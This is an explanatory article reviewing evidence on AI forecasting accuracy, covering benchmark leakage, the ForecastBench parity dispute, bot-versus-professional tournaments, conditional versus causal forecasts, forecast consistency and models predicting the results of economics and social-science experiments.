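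A model can sometimes infer the answer from the fact that the question is on the test. In 2021 someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A model that knows it is taking the test in 2025 can work out that the answer is no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and the tester already has a result. Paleka's group found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset, and at least 10% in another, could be answered in ways like this without forecasting. If a model answers 10% of a test perfectly this way and has a Brier score of 0.20 on the rest, its overall score improves to 0.18, and some of the gains from finetuning are no larger than that.

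Search engines can also leak information about later events when results are restricted by date. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and allowed only pages from before 2020, the results were about American politics, an association that dates from the 2021 attack on the Capitol. A search for "wuhan" restricted to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology. One page supposedly dated January 2024 mentioned a Nobel Prize announced that October. Filters can remove the misdated page, but they can't easily undo a ranking that reflects what people later found important.

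A model's stated training cutoff is unreliable too. GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and replied that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of the meeting. It may have guessed, since newspapers had discussed the visit in October. Telling a model to ignore outcomes in its training data doesn't solve the problem. Metaculus (2026) cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier score between models told to do this and models whose training data didn't include the outcomes.

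Other backtests use questions that nobody would have asked at the time. Daily Oracle, a benchmark whose questions come from news reports, includes one about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular Detroit block. Paleka's group estimate that over 90% of its questions are too specific in this way. News reports also cover things that happened more than things that didn't, and even weak classifiers could get more than 80% of the yes/no questions right by using shortcuts like this. Companies that have closed down get little coverage afterwards, so questions based on the news will include too few about companies failing.

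A forecaster can also top a benchmark through a lucky gamble. Suppose that in 2023 a hundred questions about American politics in 2025 all depend on who wins the next election, and that each side has an even chance. A forecaster who answers 50% every time gets a Brier score of 0.25. One who picks a winner and answers every question with certainty gets either 0, which is perfect, or 1, so the expected score is 0.5, which is much worse. But if ten developers gamble this way, five on each side, five of them will get perfect scores and beat the forecaster who answered 50%.

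These problems have undermined several claims that AI had beaten human forecasters. In one backtest of 177 questions that Metaculus reviewed, an AI system had a Brier score of 0.0934, compared with 0.0952 for a human crowd. The system's score was 0.0999 before its developers recalibrated its forecasts, and they did not recalibrate the crowd's. An informal check on a different set of questions did not reproduce the result. Backtests are still useful for choosing between versions of a system, and several developers who used strict ones later did well in live tournaments.

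### ForecastBench

ForecastBench, a live benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, tests AI systems on 500 yes/no questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from series such as share prices, inflation and counts of riots. One from September 2025 was whether a measure of expected inflation would be higher a year later. The other half are market questions, which come from betting markets and forecasting sites. One was whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by the end of September 2025. Dataset questions suit a machine that can quickly look up a long series and calculate how often it rises, while market questions more often require judgement about one-off events.

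*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters still led, with a score of 0.081. The best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, and GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.131. A forecaster would get these scores by always giving the true outcome a probability of 72%, 68% and 64%, respectively. The general public's median forecast had dropped from second place a year earlier to 22nd.

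The superforecasters and GPT-4.5 answered no questions in common, because the human forecasts date from July 2024 and OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. ForecastBench therefore adjusts scores for question difficulty. On a market question, the difficulty is the market's squared error. If the price implies a 60% chance and the event happens, the market's error is 0.16. A forecaster who said 70% has an error of 0.09, which is 0.07 better than the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates their difficulty from all forecasters' results. This method compares the superforecasters with GPT-4.5 indirectly, through other models' results, and any error in that indirect comparison carries over to the final gap between them.

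Nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, four months before the date it had projected for parity. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then assesses their reasoning and produces a final probability. Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

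The institute calculated the chance that luck would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if a system were as accurate as the superforecasters. That chance was 41% for Cassi's system, 16% and 15% for two entries from xAI, and 14% for one from Google DeepMind. Statisticians usually call a difference real only if this figure is below 5%. The tests therefore found no clear difference between these systems and the superforecasters, but a test with too few questions would also miss a real difference. The institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

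### The dispute over parity

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, soon objected in *Not So Fast* that AI systems improve every month, while the human score comes from a single round in July 2024. The superforecasters in that round worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. They normally discuss questions in teams, and randomised trials have found that teams forecast better than individuals.

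The institute agrees that its human baseline is old and that the statistical comparison gets less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Today's superforecasters may be harder to beat than those of 2024, partly because they can use AI themselves. Metaculus cites an experiment with 991 people in which help from GPT-4 Turbo, now a very old model, improved accuracy by 24 to 28%. A new round would update the baseline, but it would not answer the objection about teamwork if the forecasters worked alone again.

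Good Judgment's other main objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues had already found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with these prices, and that it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment criticizes the parity report for not examining whether the new leaders do something similar.

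In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) has since used the public data to compare 527 ForecastBench entries with the market price. After a correction for multiple testing, 442 did worse and none did better. The institute's own basic models had answered the same questions with and without the price, so their scores can be compared to measure how much the price helps. Dominus used ForecastBench's index, on which always forecasting 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100.

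| Forecaster, on market questions | Index |
|---|---|
| Basic models without the price | 51.5 |
| Basic models with the price | 68.1 |
| Submitting the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The basic models' forecasts added almost no information beyond the market price, and on average they were slightly less accurate than the price alone. The top two scores are both about five points higher than copying the price would earn, so copying can't explain them. The superforecasters had also seen the price, and one wrote that a market price of 36% was "about right".

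It is less certain that either of the top two can beat the market. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0173 better than the market's on 57 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0016 to 0.0354. Cassi's was 0.0220 better, with an interval from 0.0055 to 0.0403. Neither result is statistically significant after correcting for 527 tests. Dominus argues that the correction is unnecessary because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as its benchmark in 2024. But the institute singled out Cassi's system because it topped this leaderboard, so testing it on the same data favours it.

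Good Judgment also criticises the questions. One of the market questions asked whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a forecaster can largely answer from climate data. Good Judgment says its clients ask about new risks and unfamiliar political situations. Dominus adds that half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so traders already considered them nearly settled. Models could match human forecasters on such questions and still be much worse on harder ones.

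Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* backtest on American interest-rate decisions as evidence of such a lead. An AI system did about as well as the market, while the superforecasters did better. Before the September 2025 meeting, the superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance, and the market gave it a little over 90%. That difference changes the Brier score on a single question by less than 0.01, and the Federal Reserve has only eight scheduled meetings a year. The test is stronger evidence that the AI system copied the market, because its explanation for one forecast described relying heavily on market-based trackers.

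### Bots against professionals

FutureEval avoids the two main objections to ForecastBench because the Pros make new forecasts each season and the bots can't see them. The scores below compare a team of ten leading bots with the team of Pros. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse. On a yes/no question, for example, the bots would score −20 if they gave the true outcome a probability of 57% and the Pros gave it 70%.

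| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The bots made no visible progress against the Pros for a year, then closed almost the whole gap by the next comparison. Better models and better scaffolds (the extra software around a model) probably both contributed. In a bots-only tournament in autumn 2025, the five best scaffolded bots scored 5 to 11 points more per question than bots without scaffolds.

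*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935 for the latest gap, which implies the wide interval in the last row. The Pros could be several points ahead or behind. Small differences are hard to detect in these tournaments. If scores varied as much as they did in spring 2026, Metaculus would need about 830 questions, not 99, to distinguish a gap of 1.25 points from zero.

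Individual Pros still do better than individual bots. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in the spring, and four of the ten did so in the summer. Combining forecasts helps bots more because it cancels out some of their separate mistakes. In the spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while the team of ten bots scored −1.25. But adding weaker bots makes the combined forecast worse, and a team of all 274 bots in the summer scored −12.08.

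In the spring, the bots did best on numerical questions, where they beat the Pros by 3.47 points. They lost by 2.51 points on yes/no questions and by 5.02 on multiple-choice ones. Metaculus warns against relying on the numerical result, since there were only 21 such questions. If it were confirmed on a larger set, it would be encouraging for planning, because a numerical forecast specifies the outcome in more detail.

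### What winning the Metaculus Cup proves

The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest in which people and bots compete on the same questions. The best of Metaculus's own simple bots came 37th in summer 2025, 23rd that autumn and 33rd in spring 2026. In September 2026, other developers' bots took first, second and fifth places, according to an *Economist* article that the Hindustan Times reprinted. Jeffrey Liang of Texas won, having spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

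The result shows that a cheap AI system can beat hundreds of people at forecasting events whose outcomes nobody knew, but not that it can beat the best human forecasters, who may not have entered. Many entrants also answer only a few questions. In summer 2025, only 51 of the 551 entrants forecast more than three quarters of the questions.

*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) points out that luck also matters a great deal in a Cup, which has about fifty questions. The margin of error in FutureEval's spring comparison was 3.6 points on 99 questions and would have been about 5 points on fifty. Luck is a less convincing explanation when several unrelated bots do well, and *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places partway through the same Cup. But the article, whose writer works with the forecasting company Preseen,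 describes the results as closer to an exhibition than a strict head-to-head contest.

The Cup's scoring also favours bots. Entrants earn the most points by staying closest to the truth for longest, so they benefit from revising every forecast as soon as there is news, which a bot can do day and night. FutureEval mainly compares forecasts at a single moment, and the Pros kept a slight lead on it during the same summer. A planner often has to choose before the news arrives, so it needs a good early forecast more than a quick revision.

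Stories about profits are weaker evidence. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the betting site Kalshi. Reporters are unlikely to write about all the people who lost money there, so it is hard to know how much of the gain was luck.

### How accuracy falls with time

ForecastBench and FutureEval combine near and distant questions into one score, which hides how quickly accuracy falls as the outcome gets further away. In the best-known measurement of this decline, which studied people, the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported in 2015 that superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. The finding is about discrimination, so it doesn't show how well calibrated the two groups were.

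The comparison is easy to overgeneralize. It might mean that superforecasters can forecast five times as far ahead as other people, or that they can forecast 240 days further. The two readings agree only when other people forecast 60 days ahead.

| Ordinary forecaster | Superforecaster, if 240 days further | Superforecaster, if five times as far |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 270 days | 150 days |
| 60 days | 300 days | 300 days |
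| 1 year | 1.7 years | 5 years |

The formula for chaotic systems predicts that a forecaster who starts with a smaller error than another can forecast a fixed number of days further ahead. A fivefold advantage in range would be much better for long-range planning. Mellers' two numbers aren't enough to tell which of these is true.

The live benchmark Prophet Arena collects language models' forecasts at several scheduled times before each event. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) used it to compare models with betting markets on 1,367 events. Every model received the same news reports and the latest market prices. Many were well calibrated, but as the outcome approached, their forecasts adjusted to new information more slowly than the market did.

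A model can fall behind the market even while its own forecasts improve. Suppose both have a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.20 a month before the outcome, and by the last day the model's has fallen to 0.12 and the market's to 0.06. Late forecasts depend heavily on fresh facts, such as an injury to a star player, and traders who hear of them first can make money by trading on them, which moves the price. The models in Prophet Arena had to work from a set of search results. They could have stayed close to the market by repeating the latest price, so their own judgement must sometimes have led them to a worse forecast.

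This finding concerns the period just before an outcome, and it would hold even if no model ever beat the market at longer range. A model that reasons well but receives news late should be at the smallest disadvantage when the outcome is still far off, because there is little news to miss.

In the *Economist* article, Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, says that human forecasters still have an edge on questions about events years ahead. His opinion is informed by using his company's AI system in his own forecasting, but according to the article, competent AI forecasters have not existed for long enough to test it rigorously.

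All three claims can be true because they compare different forecasters over different time spans. A superforecaster may be able to predict events much further ahead than an ordinary person can. An AI system may match her on questions about the next two months, react more slowly than traders on the last day before a question resolves, and do worse than she does on questions about 2031.

The parity result on ForecastBench is little evidence of how well models forecast over the longest of these ranges. New systems join the main ranking 50 days after they submit forecasts. Cassi's leading entry is dated 10 May 2026, and Cassi first passed the superforecasters on market questions 50 days later, on 29 June. When the institute announced parity on 16 July, that entry's scored forecasts could have covered at most about ten weeks. The institute also reported that 17 entries had passed the superforecasters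 on dataset questions in its preliminary ranking, which systems typically join after only ten days. The superforecasters' score includes questions that took far longer to settle, and the comparison relies on the difficulty adjustment to correct for this.

A forecasting method that works over ten weeks may fail over ten years. Metaculus prompts its own bots with the advice that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, since the world usually changes slowly. But a situation with a 2% chance of ending each month has a 92% chance of lasting four months and only a 9% chance of lasting ten years. A forecaster looking ten years ahead therefore has to work out what will replace the current situation.

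Forecasts of AI progress may be an early example of this problem, because the field changes fast. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year. Some experts see the underestimates as a single large error repeated across many related questions, while others think extrapolating from historical base rates works badly in this field. Since people and machines both underestimated progress, these forecasts don't support Riviere's view that people are better at long range.

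### Questions that take years to answer

Developers have had few chances to score a language model on a forecast several years ahead. FutureEval's questions settle within a few months, and a Cup lasts four months. ForecastBench includes questions with later deadlines, such as whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030, but its superforecasters answered theirs in July 2024, so nobody can score a three-year forecast from that round before July 2027. By August 2026, Dominus could use results for only 57 of the 90 market questions that the superforecasters answered. Questions with distant deadlines are the most likely to be missing, so the human baseline is also least informative for the longest forecasts.

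The evidence about how well people forecast the distant future is not much better. Astral Codex Ten identifies only one study of 25-year forecasts and notes that it isn't evidence about AI. Daily Oracle is the closest thing to a multi-year test of language models, because for a model that can't search, questions from later years are effectively questions about a more distant future. Metaculus reports that over four years, accuracy on Daily Oracle fell by 21.5% on true-or-false questions and 11.3% on multiple-choice ones. Letting models search for news reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. These figures come from a backtest on the same news-based questions that Paleka's group criticised, so they are a poor guide to how fast accuracy falls on questions that matter to a planner.

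Astral Codex Ten describes the ideal experiment as removing all knowledge of modern events from an AI and asking it to forecast them. If a developer trained a model only on text from before 1990, for example, testers could score its 25-year forecasts in an afternoon. They would first have to check that the training data contained no later text, which would be difficult, as the misdated web pages that Paleka's group found show.

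Researchers could already run a more modest test using the forecasts that ForecastBench publishes. Each of its dataset questions can require up to eight forecasts for different future dates. They could group these forecasts by how far ahead they are and compare each group with base-rate forecasts for the same dates. This would directly measure the prediction horizon of current models on this kind of question, at least up to about two years.

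## Predicting what an action will change

Most tournament questions ask what will happen. A planner also needs to know what difference its own action would make. Even excellent records of the past can mislead it about this, because people usually act for a reason, and that reason often affects the outcome too.

### Why recessions follow interest rate cuts

Suppose the economy is weak 30% of the time when a central bank meets to set interest rates. The bank cuts rates at 90% of its meetings in a weak economy and 10% of those in a strong one. In a weak economy, the risk of recession is 40% with a cut and 50% without. In a strong economy, it is 5% with a cut and 10% without. A cut lowers the risk in both cases. On average, 10,000 such meetings would produce these results:

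| Economy and decision | Meetings | Recessions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, cut | 2,700 | 1,080 |
| Weak, no cut | 300 | 150 |
| Strong, cut | 700 | 35 |
| Strong, no cut | 6,300 | 630 |

Cutting lowers the risk of recession. If the bank cut at every meeting, the risk would be 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 5% = 15.5%, and if it never cut, the risk would be 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 10% = 22%. But recession follows 1,115 of the 3,400 cuts (33%) and only 780 of the 6,600 decisions not to cut (12%), so someone who saw only these totals might conclude that cuts nearly triple the risk.

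The figures of 33% and 12% are conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome among cases where a condition holds, whatever brought the condition about. The figures of 15.5% and 22% are causal forecasts, which give the probability if someone intervenes to bring the condition about. Writing z for the state of the economy, and do(cut) for a cut that the bank makes regardless of that state:

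P(recession | cut) = Σ P(recession | cut, z) × P(z | cut)

P(recession | do(cut)) = Σ P(recession | cut, z) × P(z)

The formulas differ only in the last term. The economy is weak at 30% of all meetings but at 79% of the meetings where the bank cuts.

An investor who knows nothing else about the economy should use the 33% when she hears of a cut, because a cut means the economy is probably weak. The bank should not use it to decide whether to cut. If the bank knows that the economy is weak, it can compare 40% with 50%. A forecaster can misjudge an action's effect when the people who made past decisions knew something that the forecaster doesn't, as the shopkeepers did when they lowered their prices because trade was already bad.

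### The outcome nobody sees

Once a central bank has cut rates, nobody can observe what would have happened if it had not. A tester can therefore score a forecast only for the action that someone took. If each question depends on a condition with a 5% chance of coming true, the tester needs about twenty questions to get one they can score. Astral Codex Ten similarly attributes the slow spread of conditional questions on prediction markets to the need to refund everyone's money when the condition fails.

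Scoring can also reward the wrong answer. By the earlier formula for the expected Brier score, a model that states 33% after every cut will score about 0.220, while one that states the correct causal figure, 15.5%, will score 0.250, no better than stating 50% every time. Finetuning on past events could therefore teach a model to give conditional answers to causal questions. The conflict disappears if the model knows whether the economy was weak, because the two kinds of forecast are then the same.

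### How models do on conditional questions

Direct tests are scarce. Astral Codex Ten's article describes one that the Forecasting Research Institute ran about a year earlier. The Institute tested whether models' skill on ordinary questions carried over to conditional ones, such as how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The models of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions and seemed not to fully understand the concept. The article gives no scores, and developers have since released much stronger models.

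The experts interviewed for the article expected conditional forecasting to improve gradually. They thought models were still worse at it than top superforecasters, but would not guess how models compared with an average smart person. The institute is working on a benchmark that should answer this better.

The same experts suggested building causal forecasts out of many conditional ones. In the central bank example, a forecaster could estimate the risk of recession for each of the four combinations of economy and decision, then weight the results by how often the economy is weak. This gives the correct 15.5% and 22%. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, far too many for a person to forecast but manageable for an AI system. At least one company already does something similar, according to the article, but nobody has studied how well it works.

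This method fails if the list leaves out something that influenced both the decision and the outcome. It also fails if the list includes something the action changes. A forecaster who holds bank lending constant, for example, will miss much of the benefit of a rate cut, because cheaper loans are one of the main ways a cut helps.

FutureSearch already sells conditional forecasts. Its customer guide, *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, explains that the system forecasts both branches together to keep them coherent, and that the condition describes the world in which the outcome happens. That describes a conditional forecast well, so a customer who wants to know the effect of her own decision should check whether the forecast estimates that effect.

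The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization, to compare ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on, as many times as they like. This shows them the range of outcomes for both choices, so they can score all three kinds of forecast in the same world. Models may predict Freeciv better than real life, but the experiment could still show how much accuracy they lose when they move from ordinary to conditional to causal forecasts.

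Astral Codex Ten also lists AI progress and the distant future among the topics on which forecasters' skill is unproven. The institute's experts said that telling a model to assume fast AI progress doesn't correct a tendency to underestimate that progress. The model just raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what the assumption implies, even though faster progress should make some events less likely. To predict which policies would help if superintelligence arrived by 2030, a model would have to handle a condition, a causal effect and fast AI progress at once.

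### Forecasts that contradict each other

Testers can check whether a model's forecasts are consistent without knowing the outcomes. Yuan and colleagues measured how badly GPT-5.1's answers to related questions contradicted one another before a model they had finetuned revised those answers.

The average squared error for opposites was 0.047, which corresponds to their probabilities adding up to about 22 percentage points more or less than 100%. For larger sets of alternatives, whose probabilities should also add up to 100%, the error was 0.224, or about 47 points. After the revision, these gaps fell to about 7 and 15 points.

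A gap of 22 points can change a decision. Suppose a model gives a price cut a 55% chance of succeeding but, when asked separately, a 67% chance of failing, which implies only a 33% chance of succeeding. If an advertising campaign has a 45% chance of succeeding, a planner that uses the first estimate will choose the price cut, while one that uses the second will choose the campaign.

Contradictions can also cost money directly. A forecaster who would pay 55 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the price cut succeeds, and 67 cents for one worth $1 if it fails, would spend $1.22 on two tickets that together always pay $1. Economists call this a Dutch book. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models about events based on stock returns and calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by trading against their answers. Models were more incoherent when the events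 had richer logical connections, and adding irrelevant details to a question sometimes increased the guaranteed profit tenfold. The questions a planner asks usually have many logical connections and many irrelevant details.

Making forecasts consistent is easier than making them accurate. Yuan's group mathematically adjusted the forecasts to a nearby consistent set, which removed every contradiction but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%, compared with 9.3% for their finetuned model. They also asked a language model not trained for this task to make the forecasts consistent. It removed every contradiction too, but made the Brier score 4% worse.

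*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) includes checks that involve a condition, unlike the three above. If a model gives a 50% chance that a rival will match a price cut, and a 40% chance that sales will rise if the rival does, it should give a 20% chance that both will happen. The paper extends this to chains of three events and allows for random noise in the forecasts, assuming that the noise is greatest near 50%.

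Checks of this kind can mark a correct forecaster as incoherent if the tester mistakes causal forecasts for conditional ones. In the central bank example, the overall chance of recession is 19.0%, which is the average of the two conditional forecasts, weighted by how often the bank cuts. The same weighted average of the two causal forecasts is 19.8%.

### Simulating worlds with many actors

The result of a price cut depends partly on what rivals and customers do next. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can simulate such situations. It uses trades on Polymarket and records of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players secretly write orders for their armies and fleets and then reveal them together.

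A planner that predicts such a world has to guess what the others will do and work out what everyone's actions will lead to:

P(outcome | my action) = Σ P(others' actions | my action) × P(outcome | everyone's actions)

To separate these two abilities, Ni's group tested each model with every player's recorded actions and again with only one player's. The table shows how often each method predicted the next Diplomacy board exactly.

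| Method | Everyone's orders known | One player's orders known |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Sol, without finetuning | 40.5% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, finetuned | 59.7% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, finetuned | 65.1% | 20.8% |
| Assume that all known orders succeed | 51.1% | 7.7% |

In movement phases, when units fight over territory, the finetuned Qwen3-8B was right 1.8% of the time when given only one player's orders. A baseline that assumes this player's orders succeed and nobody else does anything was right 1.9% of the time. No model could avoid all of these errors, because the other players' orders are secret. Scoring a single best guess also doesn't measure how well a model estimates which orders are likely, so we can't tell how close these models are to the best possible forecast.

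The models' accuracy fell less on Polymarket, where they predicted whether a price would rise, fall or stay the same over the next hour. Qwen3-8B was right 65.5% of the time when given all traders' orders and 60.2% when given only one trader's. Many test cases began with a large order, which can move the price by itself.

When models were given everyone's actions, more training data improved predictions much more than a larger model did. Pretraining also helped, with Qwen3-1.7B reaching 59.7% on Diplomacy and a model of the same design without pretraining reaching only 32.0%. When models were given only one player's actions, larger ones did little better than smaller ones. More data still helped on Polymarket, but in Diplomacy it helped mainly when players hardly interacted.

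Ni's group also compared three horizons on Polymarket. The GPT-6 models, without finetuning, overestimated the chance that a price would stay the same, by more at longer horizons. The finetuned Qwen3-1.7B matched the observed frequency at all three. It had learned how often prices change over a given period, which is easier than learning which way they will move.

Errors also accumulated when models had to predict several steps from their own earlier predictions. On a 100-point measure that compares Diplomacy pieces one by one, Qwen3-8B scored 94.1 after five steps when it knew every player's orders, but 55.4 when it knew only one player's. When it could see the true board before each step, it scored 97.9 and 86.5, respectively. On Polymarket, the finetuned models predicted a price 24 hours ahead slightly better in one jump than hour by hour, even though the hourly method had access to later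 trading activity. The GPT-6 models did better hour by hour.

To test actions that nobody had taken, Ni and colleagues replaced one player's orders in games of Diplomacy and used a program that applies the game's rules to find the true result. Sometimes the new orders led to the same board as the old ones. Qwen3-8B still predicted a difference in 60% of these cases when it had to guess the other players' orders, and in 29% when it knew them.

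A likely reason is that the model assumes different behaviour from rivals for each option. It might assume an aggressive rival when it considers a price cut and a passive one when it considers keeping the price, then attribute the whole difference in sales to the price. In Diplomacy, a planner could avoid this by assuming the same orders from the other players for every option, because they can't react until the next turn. A shop's rivals can react, so the planner has to predict how their behaviour depends on its own. The GPT-6 models predicted false differences more often when they were given the other players' orders (83% and 90% of cases) than when they weren't (40% and 46%).

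These errors affected decisions. When an agent knew only its own orders, plans it made inside the finetuned models or GPT-6-Sol succeeded more often in those models' simulations than in the real game. In another test, the agent used a finetuned model to choose the best of up to ten moves. As the number of moves grew, the predicted gain from the chosen move rose, but the actual gain barely did. Choosing the move with the highest predicted gain favours moves the model overrates. If ten moves are equally good and the forecasting errors follow a bell curve, the chosen move will on average seem better than it is by about 1.5 standard deviations of those errors.

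The simulations were still useful for training. A small model trained on 1,000 real games succeeded in 47.5% of its own games. Adding 1,000 imagined games raised this to 53.5%, compared with 54% for adding 1,000 real ones. The agent's opponents in these experiments all followed one fixed program that imitates human players, so the results may not hold against people or opponents that learn.

### Projecting how advice spreads

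Predictions about society can't be checked against a rulebook, as they can in Diplomacy. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to project how a chatbot's advice might affect society over time. Given a question and a draft answer, the model lists events that could follow, then events that could follow from those. It labels each event's likelihood and severity as low, medium or high, and its timing as days, months or years. It then describes how the most important events would affect particular groups, such as small business owners, and a model rewrites the answer to take these effects into account.

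The group tested the method on 100 requests that seem harmless but could lead to harm if someone acted on the answer. The method was over 20% better than other approaches at recognising these requests. On three existing safety tests, GPT-4o usually chose the rewritten answers.

These tests measure whether the answers seem safer, and answers can improve even if the predicted events would never happen. A model that predicts a lawsuit will probably write a more careful answer even if a lawsuit is unlikely. Even the labels for the 100 requests came from people who had read consequences that a language model drafted.

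Sun and colleagues compared a projection with history in one case, the Volkswagen emissions scandal. They gave the system a description of the plan to cheat on emissions tests, without names or dates, and it projected a legal investigation and public anger. But a model trained on accounts of the scandal could recognise it from the description. Of the errors they found in projected chains of events, 71.6% were inconsistencies between cause and effect. They list the lack of realistic probabilities for each transition as a limitation.

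Other researchers simulate individual people and compare the simulations with the real people. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction of human social media* reports some success in predicting reactions to posts. It also describes an earlier project that interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and built a simulation of each person. The simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later.

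But a simulated crowd can closely resemble a real one and still get the effect of an action wrong, as *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) argues. Suppose an advertisement raises the share of people who would visit a café from 50% to 53%. A simulation that puts the share at 51% with or without the advertisement is within two points of the real figure in both cases, but it shows the advertisement having no effect.

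### Predicting the results of experiments

Experiments provide the cleanest test of causal prediction. If the central bank tossed a coin at every meeting to decide whether to cut rates, it would cut equally often in weak and strong economies. Recession would then follow 15.5% of cuts and 22% of decisions not to cut, so the conditional forecasts would equal the causal ones, and a tester could score them against the outcomes. If the experimenters publish the results only after a model's training data ends, the model can't have seen them in training.

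*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, published in *Nature* in 2026, covers 70 survey experiments with 469 effects and almost 120,000 American participants. GPT-4 simulated how a representative sample of people would respond to each version of an experiment, and the researchers used the difference between versions as its forecast of the effect. The forecasts correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation stayed high for studies that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 in an earlier version of the work, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*.

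However, GPT-4 consistently overestimated the size of the effects, and correlation isn't lowered by this kind of error. If two advertisements would bring in 10 and 20 extra customers, forecasts of 100 and 200 would correlate perfectly with the actual numbers. A shop owner who trusted those forecasts would choose the better advertisement but might pay ten times what it was worth.

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested how well language models forecast the size of a treatment's effect. Vivalt gave models the detailed plans that economists often publish before running an experiment, and asked them to predict each treatment's effect on particular outcomes without web search. All the results first became public in 2026, after the training cutoff that each model's developer reports. After matching questions with published results and removing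 poor matches, Vivalt had 1,459 questions from 36 papers, almost all about randomised experiments.

She measured effects in standard deviations of the outcome, so that she could compare effects on test scores with effects on incomes. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations on results from May 2026 onwards. If weekly coffee sales varied between shops with a standard deviation of 40 jars, that would be an error of about two jars.

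Some of the measured error comes from the experiments, because a study with a limited number of participants misses the true effect by a random amount. Vivalt corrected for this by subtracting the square of each result's standard error, its typical random error:

corrected error = (forecast − reported effect)² − (standard error)²

The table shows the averages for results published since May. The corrected column covers only the questions with a known standard error.

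| Forecast | Mean squared error | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 0.0145 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 | 0.0149 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 0.0245 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 | 0.0323 |
| Always zero | 0.0400 | 0.0383 |

Astra's error is 39% lower than the error from predicting the average effect from the other papers, and 55% lower after the correction. Most of the improvement between models came between GPT-5.1 and the five newer models, which have similar errors. Vivalt also asked for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time. The five newer models' ranges contained it between 74.7% and 82.9% of the time, and results with wider ranges were usually harder to predict. A planner could use these ranges to decide which actions to test on a small scale first.

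Exposure to the results during training probably doesn't explain this success. The models labelled some results as familiar from papers that Vivalt had excluded because their findings were already public, but none from the papers she kept. Each model still beat the average-effect forecast after she removed up to half of the papers, starting with those it had predicted best.

Her benchmarks are simple, though, and a human expert might beat them too. The models also had unusually good information. The results of papers with longer plans tended to be easier to predict, and researchers usually test treatments they have some reason to expect will work. A planner may have only a rough idea of an action nobody has tried. The questions cover outcomes measured after various delays, so we can't tell from the overall error how far ahead the models can predict a treatment's effects.

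Even a perfect experiment usually measures only an average effect. If price cuts raise sales by an average of 5 jars a week, every shop may have gained 5 jars, or half may have gained 55 and the other half lost 45. No shop can both cut its price and keep it in the same week, so nobody can observe the effect on a single shop. Researchers can usually only compare the average effects on different kinds of shop.

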